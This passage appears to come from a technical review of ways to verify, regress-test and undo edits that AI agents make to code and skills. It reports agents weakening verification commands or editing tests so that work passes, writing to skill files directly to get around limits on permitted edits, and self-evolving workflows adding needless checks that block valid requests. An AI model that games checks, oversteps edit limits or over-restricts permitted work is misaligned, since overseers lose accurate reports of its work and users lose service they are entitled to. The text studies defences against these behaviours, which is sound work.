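A trained classifier can check a patch without running the program. ComPass reads the code before and after a patch and predicts whether the patch is overfitting. To build it, Zhang and colleagues first trained a small language model to recognize when differently written code does the same thing, using 18 rules that rewrite code without changing its effect, such as turning one kind of loop into another. They then trained the model on patches that researchers had labeled as correct or overfitting.

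ComPass correctly classified 88.35 percent of 2,274 patches for bugs in Defects4J. It missed about 11 percent of the overfitting patches and rejected about 12 percent of the correct ones.

This result is hard to interpret because developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, while repair tools produced all the overfitting ones. Some of a classifier's score could come from distinguishing human code from tool-generated code. On a smaller set of only tool-generated patches, the reported percentages correspond to 92 of 102 wrong patches caught and 5 of 28 correct ones rejected. The detection rate is similar, but the false alarm rate is higher, at about 18 percent, a rough figure because the set has only 28 correct patches.

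One of the patches ComPass wrongly accepted adds a check for a missing value. The check looks sensible, but the program can never reach it because an earlier line already handles that case. A reviewer could easily accept the patch too.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, an older language model, judge the patches. It caught 95 percent of the overfitting ones but also rejected most of the correct ones. This is weak evidence about today's models. The prompt was also confusing, because the model had to enter 0 in a field called "is_overfitting" when a patch was overfitting.

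The table applies the measured rates to the 100 patches from the start of the section, 30 of them correct.

| Check | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | Correct left, of 30 | Wrong left, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing runs | 56% | 0% | 30 | 31 |
| Comparing runs, plus a list of suspicious changes | 69% | 3% | 29 | 22 |
| Tests generated from a reference fix | 72% | 2% | 29 | 20 |
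| ComPass | 89% | 12% | 26 | 8 |

Even the best of these results leaves about one wrong patch for every three correct ones. The checks can't be ranked fairly, because their rates come from different sets of patches and one check needs a fix that nobody has in practice. All the patches were for Java programs, so the rates may not hold for skills.

### Stopping the agent from weakening the check

An agent can sometimes pass a check by making the check easier. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to guard against this. The system works out how to set up an unfamiliar software project and saves the result as scripts that other agents can reuse. One script contains a verification command, such as one that runs some of the project's tests. When the setup fails, the agent can insert, remove, move or replace individual commands, including the verification command.

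An agent that keeps failing could replace the project's tests with a command that only prints a version number. BootstrapAgent therefore compares each repair with the original plan, the evidence found in the project, and the most demanding verification command that can run locally. If the repair weakens the verification, the agent has to try again.

This comparison caught weakened or drifting repairs in 11 of 212 projects, or about 5 percent, and it may have missed others. BootstrapAgent also repeats the finished setup on a fresh machine, because a repair may depend on files left over from earlier attempts. When Fu and colleagues removed this step, four fewer projects ended up with a working setup.

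BootstrapAgent needs the comparison because it is allowed to edit the verification command. A typed edit list can leave out tests, scoring rules and approval rules. Software can then reject any edit to them by checking the edit's target. The agent could still propose new tests, as long as they don't replace the existing ones.

SWE-bench Verified protects its grading by restoring the test files before evaluating a patch, but another benchmark, DeepSWE, doesn't restore them. When Goel and colleagues undid agents' changes to tests in the same way as their changes to code, the benchmark's result differed for 26 of 11,640 changes on SWE-bench Verified (0.2 percent) and 449 of 2,889 on DeepSWE (15.5 percent). This shows that an agent's test edits can affect its grade when the benchmark doesn't restore the files, though it isn't evidence of cheating.

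Even when an agent can't edit the tests, its patch can leave a test with nothing to check, as deleting the priority line did in one of the Java builds. A system can catch this by counting how many checks run before and after the edit and treating a drop as a failure.

### Automatic checks and checks the agent has to remember

The same check can be very effective or almost useless, depending on when it runs. Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested this in *PaperAnchor* with agents that revise scientific papers. For each number, the agent writes short code, called a recipe, that calculates it from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and compares the result with the printed number. If the recipe gives 81.8421 and the printed number is 84.8, the check fails and the program returns the calculated value to the agent.

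The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the drafts. They varied only where the check was placed. In one control condition, the software rejected edits at random instead of checking them.

| How the check runs | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent may call it as a tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
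| Random refusals, no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Another model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic feedback after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic blocking of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the check as a tool made almost no difference for this model, but running it automatically removed every planted error. Feedback worked as well as blocking and took less than half as many turns, because a blocked agent has to retry the edit. The audit figure excludes the auditor's own work, which averaged another 18.6 turns per paper.

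Results with the optional tool varied by model. When offered it, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one planted error in seven, and Claude Opus 5.5 left none. Both used five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. These two models weren't tested without a check, so their results may not be due to the tool. With automatic feedback, none of the three models left any planted errors.

Feedback also worked in a further test, where the prompt told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's main results. Sonnet still corrected every planted error that made those results look better, and it never changed a recipe to match a wrong number.

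These conditions were favorable because every planted error was in a number that already had a working recipe. Nguyen and Bagci also tried the check on 300 numbers that agents had written themselves. It caught 12 of the 13 errors that two model auditors agreed on, but it also flagged 24 of the 193 numbers they agreed were right, so only a third of those 36 flags pointed to real errors. As in the bottom row of the first table, false alarms outnumber real catches when errors are rare.

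The check had caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found when they recalculated some of the numbers by hand. In the two it missed, the recipe's calculation was correct, but it measured something different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series, while the sentence referred to the 12 distinct ones. A check on a skill edit has the same weakness if the agent writes both the edit and its test, since a single misunderstanding can affect both.

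Feedback may be less suitable for edits to a live skill, because a wrong instruction could affect the next booking before the agent corrects it, whereas a wrong number in a draft does no harm in the meantime. It would be sensible to give feedback while the agent is drafting an edit, and to block the edit from going live until it passes. ANNEAL's trial runs already block edits in this way. Nguyen and Bagci caution that an agent trained or rewarded to keep a result might resist feedback more than theirs did.

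Automatic checks can fail without anyone noticing. Early versions of PaperAnchor did nothing if the check ran out of time, looked for the paper in the wrong place if the agent changed folders, and missed edits made through the command line. The last fault matters especially for typed edits, because an agent that can write to the skill file directly can bypass the list of permitted operations. The system therefore has to control access to the file.

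### Which checks do typed edits make cheaper?

Typed edits help most with checks that need to know what changed, because software can look up the operation and target instead of comparing two texts. With that information, it can send every deletion to a person and detect some of the changes on a list of suspicious ones. Detecting others, such as a condition that can never be true, requires checking the content of the edit.

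Software can also use the target to choose which cases to rerun, as Synapse does when it selects tests linked to the edited instruction. If the edit type is narrow, software can also predict the result. Suppose an agent adds the precondition about blackout dates, and a team has records of 400 past bookings, 6 of which include a blackout night. An ordinary program can find those 6. The agent's plan should change for them and stay the same for the other 394.

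If the procedure is formal, a planner can confirm this for all 400 bookings with little computation. If the skill is written in prose, the team still has to run the language model, but it can test just the 6 affected bookings and a sample of the rest. The sample is needed because a new instruction may change how the model interprets the old ones.

A typed edit is also easy to remove for a moment, which makes it cheap to confirm that a new test fails without it.

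An edit's type can sometimes rule out an error. When software filled in the numbers in PaperAnchor, the agent chose the recipe but never typed the value, so it couldn't miscopy the value. An edit to a booking skill could work the same way. The agent would point to the company's calendar of blackout dates and software would look up the dates, though the agent could still choose the wrong calendar.

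Typed edits don't reduce the work of finding the right answer for a new case, because someone still has to write the requirement or judge the result. They also don't provide the labeled examples that a classifier needs. ComPass could draw on years of patches that researchers had already judged, but no comparable collection exists for edits to skills. Teams could start one by later adding to each audit record whether the edit turned out to be right and how they found out.

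## What happens as corrections accumulate, and can they be undone?

Any correction can fix a fault or break something that worked. As an agent improves, it has fewer faults left to fix and more working behavior to break, so further corrections can eventually make it worse. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, work out when this happens for coding agents that repeatedly revise a program.

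### When another revision does more harm than good

Let *q* be the probability that the program is correct now. The repair rate *a* is the probability that a revision makes a wrong program correct, and the harm rate *b* is the probability that it makes a correct program wrong. Then

```
expected change in correctness = (1 - q) × a  -  q × b
```

This is negative when

```
q > a / (a + b)
```

With *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. On average, another revision raises a program's chance of being correct by 12.5 percentage points if that chance is 50 percent, but lowers it by about 3 points if it is 95 percent.

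If the two rates stay constant, repeated revision moves correctness towards the threshold, whether it starts above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows this for models that correct their own answers.

| Correct at the start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 85.2% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 85.8% |

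The same formula applies to a skill if *q* is the share of tasks the agent gets right. The SEPO edit described earlier fixed 17 of 30 failing examples and broke 6 of 20 working ones. At those rates the threshold is about 65 percent, and the edit had already raised the prompt's accuracy to 62 percent. The next accepted edit on that branch added only one correct answer.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, 30 faulty Python functions. The model had to revise each function three times, whether or not the current version was right. With an up-to-date test report before each revision, the results over 150 runs were:

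| After revision | Correct now | Correct at some point so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 85.3% |

These percentages imply that the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of the 123 correct ones. With a repair rate of about 15 percent and a harm rate of about 21 percent, the threshold is 41 percent, far below the 82 percent the model had already reached.

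The rates depend on the information the model is given. When it was told only whether the program had passed, 70 percent of programs were correct after the first and second revisions, and 72 percent after the third. The repair rate probably also falls over time, because the faults that survive the first revision tend to be harder to fix.

### Old error reports can bring back old faults

A revision is especially risky if the model works from an error report about an earlier version. Gao and colleagues tested this on 27 of the tasks by giving two models a correct program, along with different kinds of information. The models could return the program unchanged. The table shows how many of the 135 programs each model broke.

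| Information supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 5 | 4 |
| Error report from an earlier, wrong version | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| A note that no report was available | 0 | 10 |

For the larger model, the gap between 34 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). The gap between 34 and 17 could be due to chance. Part of the damage may therefore come simply from asking a model to revise something without telling it anything useful.

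One of the functions encodes text by moving each letter 4 places along the alphabet. The faulty version moved letters 12 places. When the smaller model received the old report with the corrected function, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

An agent that edits its own skill could make the same mistake. Suppose three hotel payments fail on Monday because of the same blackout period. The agent reads the first failure report and adds a precondition. If it then treats the other two reports as evidence about the new skill, it may add a second, stricter condition that blocks valid bookings.

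When the smaller model had a current report, it spoiled five programs by answering "STATUS: DONE" without any code, which the software treated as a broken patch. A list of permitted edits should therefore include the option to change nothing.

### Keeping the last version that passed

Gao and colleagues propose a loop that ties each piece of evidence to the exact version it describes. It relies on fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a text and change whenever the text changes.

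1. Run the tests on the current code, and store the result with fingerprints of the code and the tests.
2. Before using a result, check that both fingerprints still match. If they don't, run the tests again.
3. Let the model choose one action: keep the code, patch it, or escalate the problem.
4. Test any patch separately. If it fails, return to the last version that passed.
5. Stop only when the stored version meets the rule for finishing.

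When the researchers replayed their earlier results, they found that the fingerprint check would have blocked all 12 and all 34 of the revisions that spoiled a program after an outdated report. But the check can't show that a patch based on current evidence is right.

They then tried a guarded policy live with the 7B model. The model spoiled 13 of 135 correct programs without the guard and none with it. But with the guard it also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100. All 13 losses came from three tasks, so the reduction in harm might be due to chance. The policy also failed to meet a criterion chosen in advance, which required good evidence that it would lower the share of correct, accepted programs by less than five percentage points.

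Another experiment used 24 bugs from real Python projects and four models, some larger. Each model produced only 4 to 12 accepted repairs in 288 attempts, too few to show whether the safeguards helped. Current leading models are far more capable than any of these, and their repair and harm rates are probably very different. A team can estimate the rates for its own agent by counting how many tasks each edit fixes and how many it breaks.

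### How small losses add up in skills

Edits that are each reasonable can together make an agent worse. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite their customer service workflows to handle difficult requests. The agents kept adding checks, and the longer workflows began to reject valid but slightly unusual actions or to end tasks too early. With GPT-5.1 making the changes, the final workflows completed 41.8 percent of simple tasks. When the researchers also reminded the model of the original workflow's goals and rules, the final workflows completed 52.8 percent and did better on the difficult tasks too.

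The same could happen to an agent that can only add preconditions, since each new precondition may also block requests that would have succeeded. Yu and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the damage depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, so a small change to something that old tasks rely on can do more harm than a large change elsewhere.

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent these losses by giving each skill eight tests based on up to 64 of its past runs. Some tests check the answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and others check that it did not repeat mistakes from past failures. Software runs the tests on every proposed edit, then accepts the edit, returns it for up to three repairs, or rejects it.

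In one series of 1,000 rounds, accuracy on old tasks fell by 18.7 points without these tests and 7.3 points with them. But the tests also lowered accuracy on new tasks from 62.4 to 60.9 percent. The pattern was similar across 12 combinations of benchmarks and self-editing methods.

Keeping the tests fixed while the agent repaired a rejected edit also mattered. Of the versions accepted after a repair, 9 percent did worse on held-out old tasks, compared with 24 percent when the system rewrote the tests to suit each new candidate.

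About 6 percent of all accepted versions, with or without a repair, did worse on old tasks. If every edit carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one regression would be 46 percent after 10 edits and 95 percent after 50. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this accumulation with a fixed error budget for the whole series of edits. For example, a team might allow a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a bad edit and let each edit use half of what remains. The total risk then stays below 5 percent however many edits follow. But the tenth edit may use only about 0.005 percent, and showing that an edit is that safe would take a huge number of tests.

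### When past behavior is wrong

Tests based on a skill's past behavior can block fixes to old mistakes, just as tests generated from a faulty program can. To measure this, Yi and colleagues took 60 skills with known bugs, recorded the buggy outputs as correct, and then proposed the right fixes. The tests blocked 31 percent of the fixes. In 9 percent of cases, the repair process restored the buggy behavior.

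A rule that retires any test contradicting a known correct answer cut the share of blocked fixes to 8 percent and barely changed how many harmful edits got through. However, a working agent often doesn't have such an answer. Without one, a person may have to decide whether a failed test reveals a regression or an outdated expectation.

Yi and colleagues also audited 150 edits that agents had proposed during the main experiments and found that 38 percent were harmful. The researchers deliberately included many that their system had rejected or sent for repair, so this isn't the normal rate of harmful edits. Immediate rejections made up 30 percent of the sample but about 8 percent of proposals in the experiments.

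A public collection of skills gives a rough idea of how often changes made by people cause problems. Of 204 accepted changes to prompts or tool instructions, 23 (11 percent) later needed a fix because they had broken something. The tests would have rejected 7 of those 23 and 9 others, some of which may have caused harm that nobody fixed.

Testing each skill separately can also miss problems that arise between skills. Yi and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which two skills shared a piece of code and both changed in the same round. With separate tests, both skills still worked afterwards in 71 percent of cases. Adding a joint test raised that share to 82 percent.

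The tests can make edits easier for people to review. In one of the few experiments on how people judge edits to agents' skills, 18 software engineering students made 1,080 judgments. They were right 54.8 percent of the time when they saw only the changed text and 84.6 percent when they also saw the tests. They also worked about a third faster with the tests. Half of the edits in the audit behind these judgments were harmful, so 54.8 percent is probably little better than guessing. The tests were right about roughly 90 percent of the edits in that audit, so some of the gain may have come from students trusting the tests rather than understanding the edits better.

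The system missed harmful edits most often when their effects lasted beyond a single run. It missed 11 percent of harmful edits in the main audit, but 34 percent of those that left data behind between calls and 47 percent of those that triggered an irreversible outside action, such as sending a message too early. These effects are also the hardest part of an edit to undo.

### Reversing an edit and reversing its effects

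Suppose an agent makes the one-field edit described earlier, raising its refund limit from 500 to 5,000 euros, and an engineer notices a week later. The engineer can quickly set the limit back to 500, but the edit has had other effects by then.

| What the agent did during the week | Effect of restoring the old limit |
|---|---|
| Used the new limit for every request | The agent uses the old limit from now on |
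| Paid 12 refunds of more than 500 euros | None; the customers have the money |
| Marked the 12 cases as approved in a database | None; someone has to correct the entries |
| Told customers that large refunds need no approval | None; someone has to write to them |
| Edited another skill to stop forwarding requests under 5,000 euros | None; the other skill still has the new rule |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which software can always roll back, and the outside world, where some actions can be undone and others can't. Files, databases and settings that the team controls fall in between. Software can restore them, provided it saved the right information before the change.

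### Can an agent write its own undo instructions?

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can make useful changes to the software around it and also provide a way to undo them. For each of 600 tasks, gpt-oss-120b wrote a change, a list of what to save beforehand, and instructions for undoing the change. A program then applied and undid the change from many different starting states and checked whether each original state had returned.

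After a change raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the settings contain only the new value, so the software can't restore the old one unless it saved it. If the setting didn't exist before the change, undoing the change means deleting the setting. An undo instruction such as "set the limit to 30" therefore works only if the limit was 30 before the change.

Of the 600 changes, 478 did what the task required. The program could undo 281 of these, but the other 197 (41 percent) failed the recovery test. The failure rate varied enormously with the type of change:

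| What the change affected | Useful changes | Failed the recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 9 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Files and connections | 61 | 35 |
| Several kinds of thing at once | 60 | 31 |
| Middleware (an ordered chain of programs that handles requests) | 76 | 75 |

With the 197 changes held fixed, the model had up to four attempts to correct the undo instructions. None of the four usual kinds of feedback led to any successful corrections, and starting again without feedback led to only six.

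The main obstacle was that the model had no operations for restoring ordered lists, listeners, files or connections, though it could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules. To measure the effect, Sah and colleagues wrote a fixed program that built undo instructions with full knowledge of the original state. The program recovered 48 of the 197 changes with the basic operations and 191 with a richer set. The model recovered 180 with the richer set.

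For the 48 changes that the basic operations could undo, the feedback had been too vague. When the feedback showed exactly what still differed after the attempted undo, the model undid 38 of them. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, also improved with the richer set of operations, but by less. Of 48 changes that needed the richer set, it undid 18, up from none.

### Undoing one edit without losing later ones

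By the time someone discovers a bad edit, the agent may have made several good ones after it. Sah and colleagues compared three methods for undoing only the earlier of two changes, using 300 new tasks. The later change affected either a different part of the system or another item in the same part, such as another entry in the same list.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
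|---|---|---|
| Restore a full copy of the old state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore saved values for the parts the edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Use undo instructions written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring a full copy always failed because it also erased the later change. The model's instructions never succeeded where restoring the saved values failed, so when software can save the old values directly, it doesn't need a model to work out how to restore them. This setting favored saved values because all of the state was easy to copy.

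Saved values can fail when two edits affect the same list. Suppose a skill has steps A and B. One edit inserts X between them, and a later edit adds Y at the end:

```
original skill               A, B
after inserting X            A, X, B
after adding Y               A, X, B, Y

restore the saved list       A, B        (Y is lost)
delete only X                A, B, Y
```

Deleting X works because the inserted step has its own identity, so software can find it after the list has changed. This suggests that each typed edit operation should come with an exact inverse, a list of what to save, and a test for whether the inverse is still safe to use.

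| Operation | What to save | How to undo it | When to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a precondition | The new condition's identifier | Delete that condition | A later edit changed or merged it |
| Change a setting | The old value, and whether the setting existed | Restore the value or delete the setting | The current value is no longer the one this edit set |
| Delete an instruction | Its text, identifier and neighbours | Put it back in the same place | The neighbours have gone or moved |
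| Rewrite an instruction | The old text | Restore the old text | A later edit changed the new text |

ANNEAL stores the changes needed to undo each patch, though it never had to undo one in its main runs. Free rewrites are harder to undo selectively. Version control software can often reverse one rewrite and keep later changes, but only if the two affect different lines, and a rewrite of the whole skill will overlap with almost any later edit.

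Reversing an edit exactly can still cause problems if later edits depend on it. In the earlier example where refunds changed from euros to cents, undoing one half of the repair would leave the other half wrong. An undo can therefore do harm like any other edit, and should go through the same tests.

### Effects outside the agent's control

EvoUndo doesn't cover outside services, where the best remedy is often compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. A company can send a correction after a wrong message or ask a customer to return a refund, but neither restores the original situation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all. Actions in the last group need explicit permission.

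Some agent systems prepare for compensation. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates a compensating action for each step before work begins and runs these actions in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have acted on the result of another's mistake.

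The software also needs a record of which actions it can reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't specify which action would undo the tool's effects, who may carry it out, what it would cost to compensate for effects that can't be undone, or how long the old data remains available. The labels don't distinguish a tool that can restore deleted files for 30 days from one that deletes them permanently.

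It's easier to hold back an outside action than to compensate for it afterward. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from messages and requests, which it can hold until their release is approved. After an edit to the refund rules, a team could hold any payment that the old rules would have sent to a person for review. The edit would still take effect immediately for ordinary requests, and a mistake wouldn't cost any money until somebody released a held payment.

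*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each action already taken to the records that justified it. In the refund example, the payment log would record which version of the limit was in force. With one search, the engineer could then find the 12 payments, the customers who need a message, and the database entries to correct.
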